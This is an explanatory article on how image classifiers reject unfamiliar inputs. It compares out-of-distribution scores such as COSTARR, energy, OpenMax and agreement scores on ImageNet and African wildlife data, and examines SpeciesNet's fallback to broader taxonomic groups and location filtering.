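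where $\lambda$ is the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions.

For the bear with the prominent muzzle, the weighted features have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with those of the average wolf, because they no longer include the hump. With the raw features, the similarity is only 0.60. The coyote's raw features still have a similarity of 0.99, because it has no hump or other unexpected feature that would distinguish it from a wolf.

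COSTARR was tested on five networks trained on ImageNet. The table shows the AUROC for two of them on two sets of unseen pictures. NINCO is a collection chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet's classes. PostMax is an earlier method that divides the largest logit by the overall size of the features.

| Network and unseen pictures | Largest logit | Confidence | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
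| ResNet-50, NINCO | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-50, plants | 0.804 | 0.848 | 0.882 | 0.931 |
| Hiera-H, NINCO | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| Hiera-H, plants | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.973 |

COSTARR did best with all five networks. It also did best when the researchers set the threshold in advance on a different set of unseen pictures, as someone running a real system would have to. With Hiera-H, a large modern network, COSTARR then made 78.8 per cent of decisions on known pictures and NINCO correctly, compared with 72.3 per cent for the largest logit.

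These results make it hard to argue that networks can only notice when familiar features are missing. They don't show as clearly why COSTARR works. An animal's similarity to an average wolf falls when it has a hump, but also when it lacks pointed ears, so COSTARR's better score doesn't prove that the method detects new features.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested versions that used only the raw features or only the weighted ones. On NINCO with Hiera-H, the raw features alone scored 0.809, the weighted ones 0.807 and the full method 0.812 on a measure that also counts whether known pictures get the right label. With ResNet-50, the raw features led the weighted ones by much more, 0.681 to 0.365. But these versions also chose the label differently, so some of that difference may come from mislabelled known pictures rather than worse rejection.

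Dietterich and Guyer found that the Mahalanobis method, which also uses all the features, did very badly. Recovering the discarded information evidently isn't enough, and how a method compares the features matters too. COSTARR also needs a backbone that has learned useful features, so it can't help a network that never learned to represent a hump.

The tests also don't sort the unseen pictures by kinship, so they don't show whether COSTARR escapes the familiarity trap. The closest evidence comes from Lang and colleagues, who tried a score based on the distance between a picture's raw features and those of the most similar training picture. For unseen birds one hop away, groups of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.641 with this score and 0.701 with the largest logit. COSTARR compares features differently and might do better, but for an animal as close to a wolf as a coyote, the raw features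 may contain little information that the logit lacks.

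## A classifier for Africa's Big Five, shown six other animals

*Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2025) uses only five known classes, whereas the tests with birds, moths and ImageNet involved hundreds. This makes it much closer to the case of a wolf and husky classifier shown a bear. The known classes are the "Big Five" of African tourism: buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino. The unseen animals are impala, zebra, cheetah, giraffe, wildebeest and hippo.

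### An alarm that has to ignore impalas

Elephants raid crops and lions kill livestock, and people sometimes kill the animals in return. Some newer devices for keeping them away use a camera and a small classifier to detect dangerous animals, then sound a buzzer or set off electronic firecrackers. A closed-set classifier with five labels would classify every passing impala as one of the Big Five and trigger the device each time. Developers could train it on every species in the region, but that is a lot of work when the device only needs to recognise five.

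The pictures come from LILA BC, an online library of wildlife datasets. The researchers cropped the animals out of the photographs using MegaDetector, a network that finds animals in images. They kept every detection with a confidence of at least 0.2, which probably let in some poor crops. Automatic cameras often take several nearly identical shots of one animal, so the researchers grouped similar pictures to keep them from ending up in both the training and the test set. This left 79,285 training pictures of the Big Five, more than three quarters of them elephants and buffalo, and 5,000 pictures of each unseen species.

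They chose the six unseen species to be difficult. A giraffe's or cheetah's coat can look like a leopard's in poor light, and a hippo is shaped roughly like a rhino. The cheetah belongs to the same family as the lion and the leopard, and the impala and wildebeest belong to the same family as the buffalo. The other three share only an order with one of the Big Five. None shares a genus with a known class, so this test has no equivalent of the coyote.

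### Four backbones

The researchers compared four pretrained backbones and left their weights unchanged. Three came from wildlife models: SpeciesNet and MegaClassifier, both trained on camera-trap pictures, and BioCLIP, trained on ten million pictures of animals, plants and fungi. The fourth was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained a small two-layer network on top of each backbone to choose among the five labels. They showed it the rare rhino pictures more often and altered them heavily for variety.

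| Backbone | Elephant | Buffalo | Lion | Leopard | Rhino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeciesNet | 48% | 80% | 8% | 32% | 11% |
| MegaClassifier | 88% | 88% | 84% | 90% | 29% |
| BioCLIP | 83% | 89% | 76% | 94% | 34% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 95% | 91% | 96% | 53% |

The table shows how many pictures of each known animal got the right label, before any rejection. Muthivhi and colleagues conclude that general features suit the task better than features from wildlife models. Their comparison with SpeciesNet is doubtful, though, because they had to convert its weights from one software format to another and can't guarantee that the conversion was stable. SpeciesNet recognised only 8 per cent of lions, and a model trained on some 60 million wildlife pictures should do better. MegaClassifier was also at a disadvantage, because it learned mostly from North American and European animals.

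### From softmax to energy

The simplest rejection score is the highest softmax probability, and the next simplest is the highest logit. The third is energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues computed by taking the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Strictly, energy is minus this number, but without the minus sign a higher score means "more familiar", as with the other two.

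In the earlier example, a wolf with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 and a bear with −3.0 and −4.5 both got a confidence of 82 per cent, so no threshold on the softmax can separate them. Energy can, with 2.2 for the wolf and −2.8 for the bear. So can the highest logit, which is 0.2 below the energy score for both animals. This follows from the definition of the softmax:

$$\ln \sum_j e^{o_j} = o_{\max} - \ln(\text{confidence})$$

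At a confidence of 82 per cent, the last term adds 0.2. With five classes, confidence can't fall below 20 per cent, so the term never adds more than 1.61. When logits vary between pictures by much more than that, energy and the highest logit rank the pictures almost identically. The term can also shift the energy score in the wrong direction. If two pictures have the same highest logit, the one classified with less confidence gets the more "familiar" score.

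### OpenMax

OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds an "unknown" class without training on pictures of it. For each class, after ordinary training, the method averages the lists of logits from the training pictures that the network labelled correctly. It then measures how far each of these pictures lies from the average and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest). The curve gives the probability that a new picture is too far from the average to belong to the class.

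For a new picture, OpenMax moves a share of each leading class's logit to "unknown". The share grows with the picture's distance from the class average and is smaller for lower-ranked classes. The softmax then runs over the known classes and "unknown" together. In an invented example, a picture of a hippo gets a high logit for "rhino" but lies far from the rhino average, so OpenMax moves 60 per cent of that logit to "unknown".

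| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhino | 6 | 95% | 2.4 | 16% |
| Elephant | 3 | 5% | 3 | 29% |
| Buffalo | 1 | 1% | 1 | 4% |
| Unknown | | | 3.6 | 52% |

The system labels the hippo "unknown". It also rejects a picture if the top class's probability is too low, because some pictures lie close to a class average but still fit no class well.

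Moving a share of a logit makes sense only if the logit is positive. If the method moved all of the bear's −3.0 for "wolf" to "unknown", the "wolf" logit would rise to zero, "unknown" would get −3.0, and the probability of "wolf" would rise from 82 to 94 per cent. A network with a thousand classes usually gives its leading classes positive logits, but one with two or five classes may not.

On a test of 80,000 images, OpenMax got 3,450 more right than a threshold on the softmax did. The test included 15,000 images from categories outside the training set and 15,000 artificial images made to fool networks. Bendale and Boult admit that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is a variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark.

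### Neighbours and averages

Two other scores measure distance between the backbone's features, which are computed before the logits. One is the distance to the nearest neighbours among the stored pictures, usually to the $k$-th nearest, so that a single odd picture matters less. The other is the distance to the average of each class. An average is quick to compute and store, but unlike the neighbour distance, it can mislead when a class contains separate groups. If half the elephant pictures are in colour and half in infrared, their average may lie between the two groups, where there are no elephant pictures.

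Muthivhi and colleagues checked the small network's prediction against the class with the nearest average. The system accepts the picture if the two classes match and rejects it otherwise. They trained a second version with a contrastive loss, which gives altered copies of the same picture similar features. This version uses a vote among the 50 nearest neighbours instead of the nearest class average.

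A yes-or-no answer throws away how strongly the two opinions agree, so the researchers later turned agreement into a score. The clearest form is in their follow-up, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*. They invert the distances to the $n$ class averages, so that closer classes get larger numbers, and turn these into probabilities $v$ with a softmax. With $p$ for the classifier's own probabilities, the score is

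$$A = \big(1 - \mathrm{JS}(v, p)\big)\left(1 - \frac{H(v)}{\log_2 n}\right)\left(1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 n}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 if one class has all the probability and $\log_2 n$ if all $n$ classes are equally likely. The score is high only if the two lists are similar and each gives most of its probability to one class. In this invented example, the classifier always gives "rhino" a probability of 90 per cent, and "elephant" and "buffalo" 5 per cent each.

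| Rhino, elephant and buffalo according to the class averages | Score |
|---|---|
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.16 |
| 15%, 70%, 15% | 0.09 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |

The last row is the useful one when a picture lies far from everything. The inverted distances are then all close to zero, so the softmax gives them nearly equal values and the score drops sharply, however confident the classifier is.

### Results on the six unseen animals

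The next table is for the ImageNet backbone, the best of the four. GROOD is an earlier method that combines the classifier's output with distances to class averages.

| Rejection score | AUROC | Unseen animals rejected | Elephants labelled correctly | Rhinos labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.744 | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| Highest logit | 0.750 | 70% | 68% | 23% |
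| Energy | 0.751 | 69% | 75% | 30% |
| OpenMax | 0.724 | 70% | 62% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.737 | 77% | 56% | 36% |
| Agreement score | 0.801 | 87% | 61% | 29% |
| GROOD | 0.824 | 89% | 63% | 53% |

The energy score barely improved on the softmax here. In the tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues, the level of the logits had carried much extra information, but ordinary training doesn't constrain that level, so there was no reason to expect the same from every network. OpenMax did slightly worse than the plain softmax.

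Muthivhi and colleagues write that energy's AUROC of 0.751 is the highest, but their table gives 0.824 for GROOD, 0.801 for the agreement score and 0.762 for Center Loss, a training method that pulls the features of each class together. They may have written the text before adding some of the table's rows.

They also recommend the yes-or-no version of agreement, mainly because it has the best AUTC, a measure that penalises overlapping scores and is better when lower. It reached 0.306, against 0.322 for GROOD and 0.408 for the softmax. This advantage is largely an artefact. If a score can only be 0 or 1, its AUTC is the average of the two error rates, which equals one minus the AUROC. The AUROC here was a modest 0.693. A continuous score can rank animals better and still get a worse AUTC because its values lie close together. The supplement also reports that the yes-or-no version rejected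 89 per cent of the unseen animals while still labelling most of the known ones correctly. That would imply an AUROC above 0.8, so the two tables are inconsistent for this method.

Rejection was much worse with the other backbones. The AUROC for energy was 0.694 with BioCLIP, 0.531 with MegaClassifier and 0.537 with SpeciesNet, and the last two are close to guessing. A network that barely recognises lions can't be expected to reject impalas reliably, which fits the link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and rejection.

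### An alarm with an AUROC of 0.75

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the score ranks a Big Five animal above one of the six others in three out of four pairs. A farmer instead needs to know how often the alarm goes off by mistake and how often it fails to go off when it should.

Suppose the rates in the table hold and 1,000 animals pass the camera, of which 100 are elephants and 900 are harmless animals such as impalas and zebras. With energy, 276 harmless animals and 75 correctly labelled elephants set off the alarm. With GROOD, those numbers fall to 96 and 63. A few more elephants would set it off under the wrong name, since an elephant labelled "buffalo" still counts as dangerous. Without rejection, all 900 harmless animals would set it off, so either score greatly reduces false alarms. But most of the alarms are still false, and with GROOD up to 37 of the 100 elephants don't set off the alarm.

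The classifier does worst on rhinos. It recognised only 53 per cent of them without energy and 30 per cent with it. The study's thresholds maximise the sum of the two success rates, which treats missed animals and false alarms as equally bad. If missing a rhino is more dangerous than a false alarm, the farmer should lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

The thresholds are also better than a real user could expect, because Muthivhi and colleagues set them with the help of 9,000 pictures of the same six unseen species and tested on the other 21,000. A real user would not have pictures of unexpected species to help set the thresholds.

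### Animals the backbone had already met

The small network on top wasn't trained on any of the six species, but the backbone was trained on some of them. ImageNet's standard list of a thousand categories includes the impala, zebra, cheetah and hippopotamus, but not the giraffe or wildebeest. The reference given for the ImageNet backbone appears to be DINO, which trains without labels, so this backbone was probably never trained on the label "zebra". It would still have learned its features partly from pictures of zebras, and those features may separate zebras well from elephants.

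This could make rejection look easier than it would be for a truly new animal. Lang and colleagues trained their bird and insect networks from scratch to avoid the problem. Comparing results for zebras and impalas with those for giraffes and wildebeest would be a simple check, but Muthivhi and colleagues report only one figure for all six species.

Prior exposure to an animal clearly isn't enough by itself. BioCLIP and SpeciesNet had presumably seen all six animals, SpeciesNet perhaps many thousands of times, and both did worse than the ImageNet backbone. Rhinos aren't among ImageNet's thousand categories, yet the ImageNet backbone recognised more of them than any other backbone did.

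Earlier exposure to zebras isn't a problem for someone building an alarm, because anyone can download a backbone trained on images of zebras, and the zebras at the fence will look much like those. It matters if the result is used as evidence about unseen animals in general.

The same question arises for the wolf and husky classifier of 2016. The usual version of Inception was also trained on ImageNet, whose categories include wolves, huskies and four kinds of bear. This probably made little difference in that experiment, because the features came from near the start of the network, and a network can learn to detect edges and colours without training on bears. If someone repaired the classifier with features from the end of a modern ImageNet network, only the last layer would have been trained without bears. A good rejection rate for bears would then be weak evidence that the classifier would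 reject an animal missing from ImageNet.

### The follow-up on African and Swedish animals

In the October 2025 study, Huo and colleagues used a newer backbone, BioCLIP-2. They trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups found in Sweden. Hippo and wildebeest, which were unseen in the first study, were now among the classes used in training. Both classifiers had to reject zebras, giraffes, baboons, porcupines and many kinds of antelope.

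| Rejection score | AUROC, African classifier | AUROC, Swedish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.931 | 0.912 |
| OpenMax | 0.925 | 0.916 |
| GROOD | 0.930 | 0.751 |
| PostMax | 0.942 | 0.806 |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 0.978 |
| VIM | 0.935 | 0.943 |
| Agreement score | 0.934 | 0.954 |

NNGuide adjusts the classifier's confidence by the distance to the nearest known pictures. VIM is another method that works on a finished network. PostMax is the method COSTARR had beaten on ImageNet.

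The choice of score explains little of the jump from 0.75 to 0.93, since plain softmax showed it too. Both the backbone and the pictures had changed. The researchers now required a MegaDetector confidence of 0.5, kept only pictures with a single animal, and removed very dark and very bright ones. Pictures from a farmer's camera aren't filtered this way, and many of the animals that matter come at night. Some of the unseen animals, such as ostriches, also look nothing like the known ones.

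Prior exposure is a possible explanation here too. Part of the data came from TreeOfLife, and the paper cites the same work for TreeOfLife as for BioCLIP-2. The backbone may therefore have been trained on some of the test species, or on some of the same pictures. Huo and colleagues didn't test for this.

GROOD did best on the African data but came eighth of the nine methods on the Swedish data. Huo and colleagues argue for the agreement score because it is among the top three on both datasets, and they describe it as the most consistent. But VIM is also in the top three on both, and its two results are closer together. The agreement score was barely better than the plain softmax on the African data and about 0.04 better on the Swedish data.

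Another weakness of the Swedish test is that its unseen animals came from the same African collections as the African classifier's training data. The researchers give this as the reason the African test is harder. The Swedish classifier may have rejected some zebras because of dry grass or the type of camera. A photo of an unfamiliar animal in a Swedish forest would be a more useful test.

### Nineteen scores in one

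If different scores fail on different animals, combining them may help. *COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) does this for species recognition, using 19 measures for each picture, including confidence, several distances to neighbours and the overall size of the features. One measure resembles agreement, but it measures how far apart the classifier's label and the label predicted from the nearest neighbours are in the family tree. A disagreement between two gulls therefore counts much less than one between a bird and a plant.

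A random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, learned to turn the 19 numbers into one rejection score. Like outlier exposure, this training needs examples of outside pictures, but it leaves the species classifier unchanged.

The most relevant test used a classifier for 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates. The researchers set the threshold so that it rejected 1 per cent of the pictures of known animals that the classifier had labelled correctly, then counted how many pictures from outside those groups it rejected.

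| Outside pictures | Highest softmax probability | COOD |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates not found in Norway | 29% | 66% |
| Norwegian plants, insects and other non-vertebrates | 58% | 91% |
| Objects and scenes without organisms | 55% | 95% |

COOD more than doubled the share of foreign vertebrates caught, even under the strict limit of 1 per cent. The closest relatives were the hardest to reject, which matches the familiarity trap. But about a third of the foreign vertebrates still passed, and their row rests on only 230 pictures. The random forest had also trained on other pictures from the same three collections, an advantage the softmax lacked. How well COOD handles a kind of outsider missing from its training remains open, though the experience with "other" classes suggests that it would do less well.

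Hogeweg and colleagues looked separately at known animals that the classifier had labelled wrongly. Some of these mistakes were serious: the classifier was more than 80 per cent confident in a label far from the right one in the tree. COOD rejected 15 per cent of these and the softmax 8 per cent. Rejecting such pictures is useful in practice, but a strict test of rejection would count it as an error because the animals belong to known classes.

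### No detector for everything

None of these scores is best in every case. One reason is that practically any rejection score does no better than chance on some outside inputs, even if it uses perfect knowledge of how probable every picture is in the training distribution. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

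A picture consists of many thousands of numbers and a score is a single number, so many different pictures share the same score. An outside source can therefore deliver a different mix of pictures but exactly the same mix of scores. The detector then rejects the same share of pictures from both sources, whatever the threshold.

For example, suppose half the known pictures show elephants and half show rhinos, and pictures of either animal score 0.9 by day and 0.4 at night. A second source contains only elephants, with the same proportion of day and night pictures. Its scores have the same distribution as those of the known pictures, so the AUROC is 0.5. A score that is higher for elephants than for rhinos would detect this difference, but would miss some others. The paper's example uses points scattered around a centre, with a score that depends only on the distance from it. Moving all the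 points onto a single straight line while keeping those distances changes their distribution without changing any of the scores.

The theorem doesn't prove that a detector must fail on impalas. The "outside" source in the example consists entirely of ordinary elephants, which nobody wants a detector to reject. It counts as outside only because the broadest definition of the task includes every distribution other than the training distribution. But a detector also can't tell real unseen animals from known ones when both get the same mix of scores, and the birds that share a genus with a known species come fairly close to that.

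Zhang and colleagues also note that if the outside pictures never occur among the known ones, a perfect model of the training distribution would give them a probability of zero and could reject them all. A clear photograph of a wildebeest meets this condition, because it can't be a photograph of a buffalo. But a dark blur at the edge of the frame might be either animal, and where known and outside pictures overlap like this, no method can avoid all errors.

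Real models aren't perfect, and a tiny error is enough to make them fail. Suppose there are a million possible known pictures, all equally probable, and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that wrongly shifts 1 per cent of the total probability to the impossible pictures gives each of them a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 it gives each known picture. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to known pictures drops by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83, which nobody would notice in an ordinary test. The researchers suspect that errors of this kind explain why some models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher probabilities to house numbers than to those photographs.

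The other option is to specify in advance which outsiders matter. The best possible score for telling the known animals from the outsiders is the ratio of a picture's probability in one group to its probability in the other. That ratio can't be computed exactly for photographs, but someone building an alarm for one valley can list nearly all the large animals that live there. The builder can then photograph them, use the pictures for training or to set the threshold, and measure how often each species sets off the alarm. Each species has to be measured separately, because a score that rejects impalas well may still accept most hippos.

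## SpeciesNet and the option of naming a broader group

Someone building an alarm for one valley can list nearly all its large animals, but a tool for cameras worldwide needs a much longer list. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for wildlife cameras, has more than 2,000 labels. If no species scores high enough, the program around the classifier can answer with a genus, a family or just "animal".

Google trained *SpeciesNet* on over 65 million pictures, according to the model's documentation. Some came from public collections and others from users of Wildlife Insights, a platform for camera-trap pictures. The labels include species, broader groups such as mammals or the cat family, and non-animal categories such as "blank" and "vehicle".

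### Finding the animal first

The program starts with MegaDetector, which draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles but doesn't tell species apart. It then cuts out the animal, resizes the crop to 480 by 480 pixels and passes it to the classifier.

Cropping helps most with small or distant animals. If a deer is 200 pixels wide in a picture 2,000 pixels wide, shrinking the whole picture to a width of 480 pixels leaves 48 for the deer, while a crop keeps all 200. In *To crop or not to crop* (2024), Ahumada, Beery and colleagues compared the two approaches on a very large collection in which a few species are common and most are rare. Adding the detector improved the macro-average F1 by around 25 per cent. F1 combines two shares for each species: how many of its pictures the classifier finds, and how many of the pictures given its name really show it. The macro average counts every species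 equally, however rare. The improvement also appeared on two public collections.

Cropping also removes most of the background, so a classifier like the one from 2016 would have less snow to rely on. But cropping doesn't add any labels to the ones the classifier can choose from.

The detector only has to separate animals from everything else, so it can find an animal even if its species has no label. The program can then return "animal".

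Google's standard program classifies only the box with the highest detector confidence. If a wolf and a bear are in the same picture, one of them gets no species label. A second program, from the MegaDetector software package, classifies every animal detected with a confidence of at least 0.1. This is close to what Dietterich and Guyer suggested for pictures in which a familiar animal hides an unfamiliar one.

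### The order of decisions

The standard program applies a series of rules. If the detector finds a person or a vehicle with high confidence, the program returns that label. If the classifier gives "blank" a high score and the detector finds little sign of an animal, it returns "blank". Otherwise it takes the most probable species and checks it against the camera's location, if the user has supplied one. When the species score is too low, the program looks for a broader group with a good score. If it finds none, it returns "animal" when the detector has found one with reasonable confidence, and "unknown" otherwise.

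Google designed these rules mainly to save reviewers time, and prefers a correct family to a risky guess at the species. One rule could hide an animal the model was never trained on. If the score for "blank" is above 0.99, the program labels the image "blank" whatever the detector has found. A well-camouflaged lizard that resembles nothing in the training set might be missed this way.

### Climbing the family tree

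Each label in SpeciesNet comes with its place in the biological family tree. The probability of a group $G$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the species in it:

$$P(G) = \sum_{s \in G} p_s$$

The program first checks whether the most probable species passes a threshold and, if so, returns that species. If not, it adds up the probabilities within each genus and checks again, then does the same for families, orders, classes and finally the whole animal kingdom. It stops at the first group that passes. In the MegaDetector package, the default threshold is 0.65 when the user gives no location.

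In the following invented example, the classifier knows only four species. The last two pictures show animals that have no label.

| Picture | Coyote | Grey wolf | Red fox | Brown bear | Best genus | Best family | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear coyote | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 96% | 99% | coyote |
| Blurred coyote | 45% | 35% | 15% | 5% | 80% | 95% | genus *Canis* |
| Golden jackal | 40% | 15% | 40% | 5% | 55% | 95% | dog family |
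| Wolverine | 20% | 15% | 20% | 45% | 45% | 55% | order Carnivora |

For the blurred coyote, no species reaches 65 per cent, but coyote and wolf together have 80 per cent, so the program answers with their genus, *Canis*. The golden jackal also belongs to *Canis*, but the fox gets so much of the probability that the program goes up to the family. The wolverine belongs to neither the dog family nor the bear family, and the program goes up to the order. All four answers are correct, including the two for animals the classifier was never trained on.

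In the real program, the classifier passes on only its five most probable labels. Suppose it spreads the probability for an unfamiliar antelope evenly over 20 species, with 5 per cent each. The five labels add up to 25 per cent, so no group passes the threshold, not even the animal kingdom. Google's standard program would then answer "animal" or "unknown". The second program, judging by its code, appears to keep the most probable species with its score of 5 per cent. Anyone who reads only the names in the output would take this for an identification.

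### The same method with only wolves and huskies

The earlier picture of a bear scored 82 per cent for "wolf" and 18 per cent for "husky". The "wolf" score is above the 65 per cent threshold, so the program uses that label and doesn't try a broader group. If another picture of a bear scored 50 per cent for each, the program would add the two scores and label the bear as a member of the genus *Canis* with 100 per cent confidence.

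A higher threshold can't prevent this, because a group that contains every known class always gets 100 per cent. A picture of a desk would also be labelled a canid. With the four species in the table, the broadest label for a desk would be "Carnivora".

The fallback works only when the score is split among several known classes. The jackal in the table was placed in the right family because coyote and fox got equal shares. Without a label for foxes, "coyote" might have got 75 per cent, and the program would have called the jackal a coyote. A long list of labels helps because it gives the program more classes to split the score among. But the program can still fall into the familiarity trap that Lang and colleagues describe if an unseen species looks almost exactly like one on the list.

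### Training a network to stop at the right level

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, measured how often a network stops at the right level. They built the tree into the network itself. At every branching point, a separate softmax divides the probability among the branches below, and the probability of a class is the product along its path. For example:

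$$P(\text{coyote}) = P(\text{dog family}) \cdot P(\textit{Canis} \mid \text{dog family}) \cdot P(\text{coyote} \mid \textit{Canis})$$

With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the dog family gets 0.9, *Canis* gets 0.72 and "coyote" gets 0.36. At a threshold of 0.65, the answer is *Canis*. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members, as in SpeciesNet.

The training, however, adds a penalty that pushes the network towards equal probabilities at branching points that a training picture doesn't belong under. A picture of a car, for instance, trains it to give each kind of dog equal probability. This resembles outlier exposure, except that the outside pictures come from other known classes. The penalty would have no effect on a classifier with only wolves and huskies, because there is just one branching point and every training picture belongs under it.

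The researchers used 100 ImageNet classes, held out 17 of them for testing, and trained ResNet-50s from scratch. For an unseen class, the correct answer was the nearest group in the tree that the network had learned. For a junco, a small North American bird, "bird" counted as correct. They chose the threshold using only pictures of the training classes, which someone running a real system could also do.

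The network gave the correct answer for 73 per cent of the pictures of unseen classes and 74 per cent of those of known classes. Without the option of naming a broader group, it got about 83 per cent of the known ones right. The drop is less serious than it looks, because a correct but broader answer, such as "bird" for a known finch, counts as an error. In a closely related version of the method, the average distance between the given answer and the correct one stayed at about 0.40 steps in the tree.

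The 73 per cent is probably too optimistic for an animal like the coyote, because only two of the 17 held-out classes were closely related to the known ones. When the network got an unseen picture wrong, it usually gave an answer that was too specific, such as the name of one kind of finch for the junco.

Linderman and colleagues also measured how well the path probability separates pictures of known classes from pictures of unseen ones, without requiring the classifier to name the right group. They repeated this with all thousand ImageNet classes, holding out 229.

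| Classes before holding some out | Rejection score | AUROC, close relatives | AUROC, distant classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary confidence | 0.725 | 0.926 |
| 100 | Path probability | 0.794 | 0.951 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary confidence | 0.743 | 0.804 |
| 1,000 | Path probability | 0.729 | 0.824 |

The tree helped with the shorter list, although the result for close relatives comes from only two classes. With the longer list it made little difference, and close relatives became slightly harder to reject. Distant classes were also harder to reject with the longer list, but "distant" means something slightly different in the two tests, so the number of classes doesn't account for the whole drop. These networks also learned from far fewer pictures than SpeciesNet, so their results can't replace a test of SpeciesNet itself.

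### Ruling out species by location

Google warns that SpeciesNet may label an animal in England a kangaroo if it isn't given a location. The user can therefore supply a country, and also a state for pictures from the United States. If the most probable species is on the list of animals that don't occur there, the program instead names a broader group that does.

SpeciesNet could instead have removed the impossible species and rescaled the rest, but that would again force a choice among the species left. Suppose a picture from Britain gets 90 per cent for coyote, 6 per cent for red fox, 3 per cent for grey wolf and 1 per cent for brown bear. Of these four, only the fox lives wild in Britain. Rescaling would raise "red fox" from 6 to 100 per cent, despite the weak evidence for a fox in the picture. Moving up the taxonomic tree gives a broader answer, such as the dog family, which allows for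 the possibility that the animal is an escaped coyote or an unusual dog.

The filter helps with unseen animals when the wrong label belongs to a species from somewhere else. If an unlisted Asian deer is labelled as an American one, the filter replaces the label with a broader group, but it has no effect if the label belongs to another deer from the same country. The filter also covers a whole country or state, even if a species lives in only a small part of it. The island fox lives only on a few islands off southern California, but a rule for the state presumably has to allow it, so a grey fox on the mainland could still be labelled as an island fox.

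The location rules can be wrong. Google made SpeciesNet freely available in March 2025, a year before Birch and Morris (2026) described its use in *Where wild things roam*. In December 2025, the GitHub user agentmorris (2025) corrected several errors that users had reported in the first update to the rules, *Taxonomy geofence update*. Even correct rules go out of date when a species spreads. Biologists would especially want to know about the first coyote in a new country, but the filter removes its name. The output file keeps the classifier's original labels in a separate field, so a reviewer can still find the name there.

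### What a longer list can't do

There are roughly 6,500 species of mammal and 11,000 species of bird, so even 2,000 labels leave out most of them. But a few common species account for most pictures from any camera, so if the list covers those species, most pictures will show a listed animal. Unlisted animals tend to be rare, and they often have a close relative on the list, which makes them harder to recognize as unlisted.

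A model may still fail to identify a species that it has a label for. According to Wildlife Insights' notes on its AI models, the model can't make a correct prediction with enough confidence to pass the threshold for species with fewer than 1,000 pictures. Norman (2022), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, found that excluding the rarest species from a tropical forest dataset raised accuracy from 72.8 to 76.3 per cent. However, excluding them leaves the model without labels for animals that still live in the forest. Adding training pictures, which doesn't have this drawback, gave an accuracy of 82.8 per cent.

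There is little independent evidence on how SpeciesNet handles unlisted animals. The Big Five test used only SpeciesNet's backbone, after a doubtful software conversion. Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, applied the system to pictures of feral cats and pigs from Queensland, but both animals live on several continents and are presumably on the list. No field test seems to have counted how often SpeciesNet gives an unlisted animal the name of a listed species.

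Indirect signs suggest that the general model is weaker in some regions. Ahumada and colleagues write that accuracy falls when a model is used outside the ecosystems it was trained in. A newer copy of the documentation, on Ecosyste.ms' *SpeciesNet* page, suggests training the model further on local species it handles badly. It lists nine regional classifiers as of June 2026, eight of them based on SpeciesNet. Four are for Australia, with between 46 and 212 categories. Another is for cameras in Ohio that point straight down at small animals, where the unusual view may be as much of a problem as the species.

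Regional versions can also bring the original problem back. The Hawaii version, which has 13 categories, may recognise those animals better than the general model does. But if someone uses it alone, there are fewer possible labels for a species that has just reached the islands, and the model may give that species one of the 13 with high confidence.

### What reviewers still have to find

A reviewer who sees a broad answer like "dog family" knows that the picture needs a closer look. A wrong species name with a high score gives no such warning, and neither does "blank". Wildlife Insights reports a precision of 99.3 per cent for "blank". If that held for a new survey, about 7,000 of every million pictures labelled "blank" would not be blank.

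Reviewers can find wrong species names more easily when few other pictures have the same name. Suppose a survey has 100 pictures of an unlisted antelope. The program gives 60 of them a broad label and the other 40 the name of a single listed species. If that species is rare and only 20 other pictures have its name, a reviewer can check all 60 pictures with that name in a few minutes and find the mistake. If it is a common species with 30,000 pictures, a random check of 300 would include an average of 0.4 pictures of the antelope. The reviewer would probably see none, and would correctly conclude that the labels for the common species are very accurate.

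## Home cameras of 2026 that describe wildlife in words

SpeciesNet can only give names from its list. Some home security cameras now come with software that has no such list and describes each clip in a sentence. It could call an animal a bear, a raccoon, or "a dark animal that is hard to make out". Amazon's camera company, Ring, launched this feature as Video Descriptions in June 2025. The feature had expanded to other regions by August 2026, according to an updated announcement by Amazon (2025). Wyze and Google offer similar services. The software still gets animals wrong, and some of its mistakes look much like those of a closed-set classifier.

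### Bears that were raccoons or people

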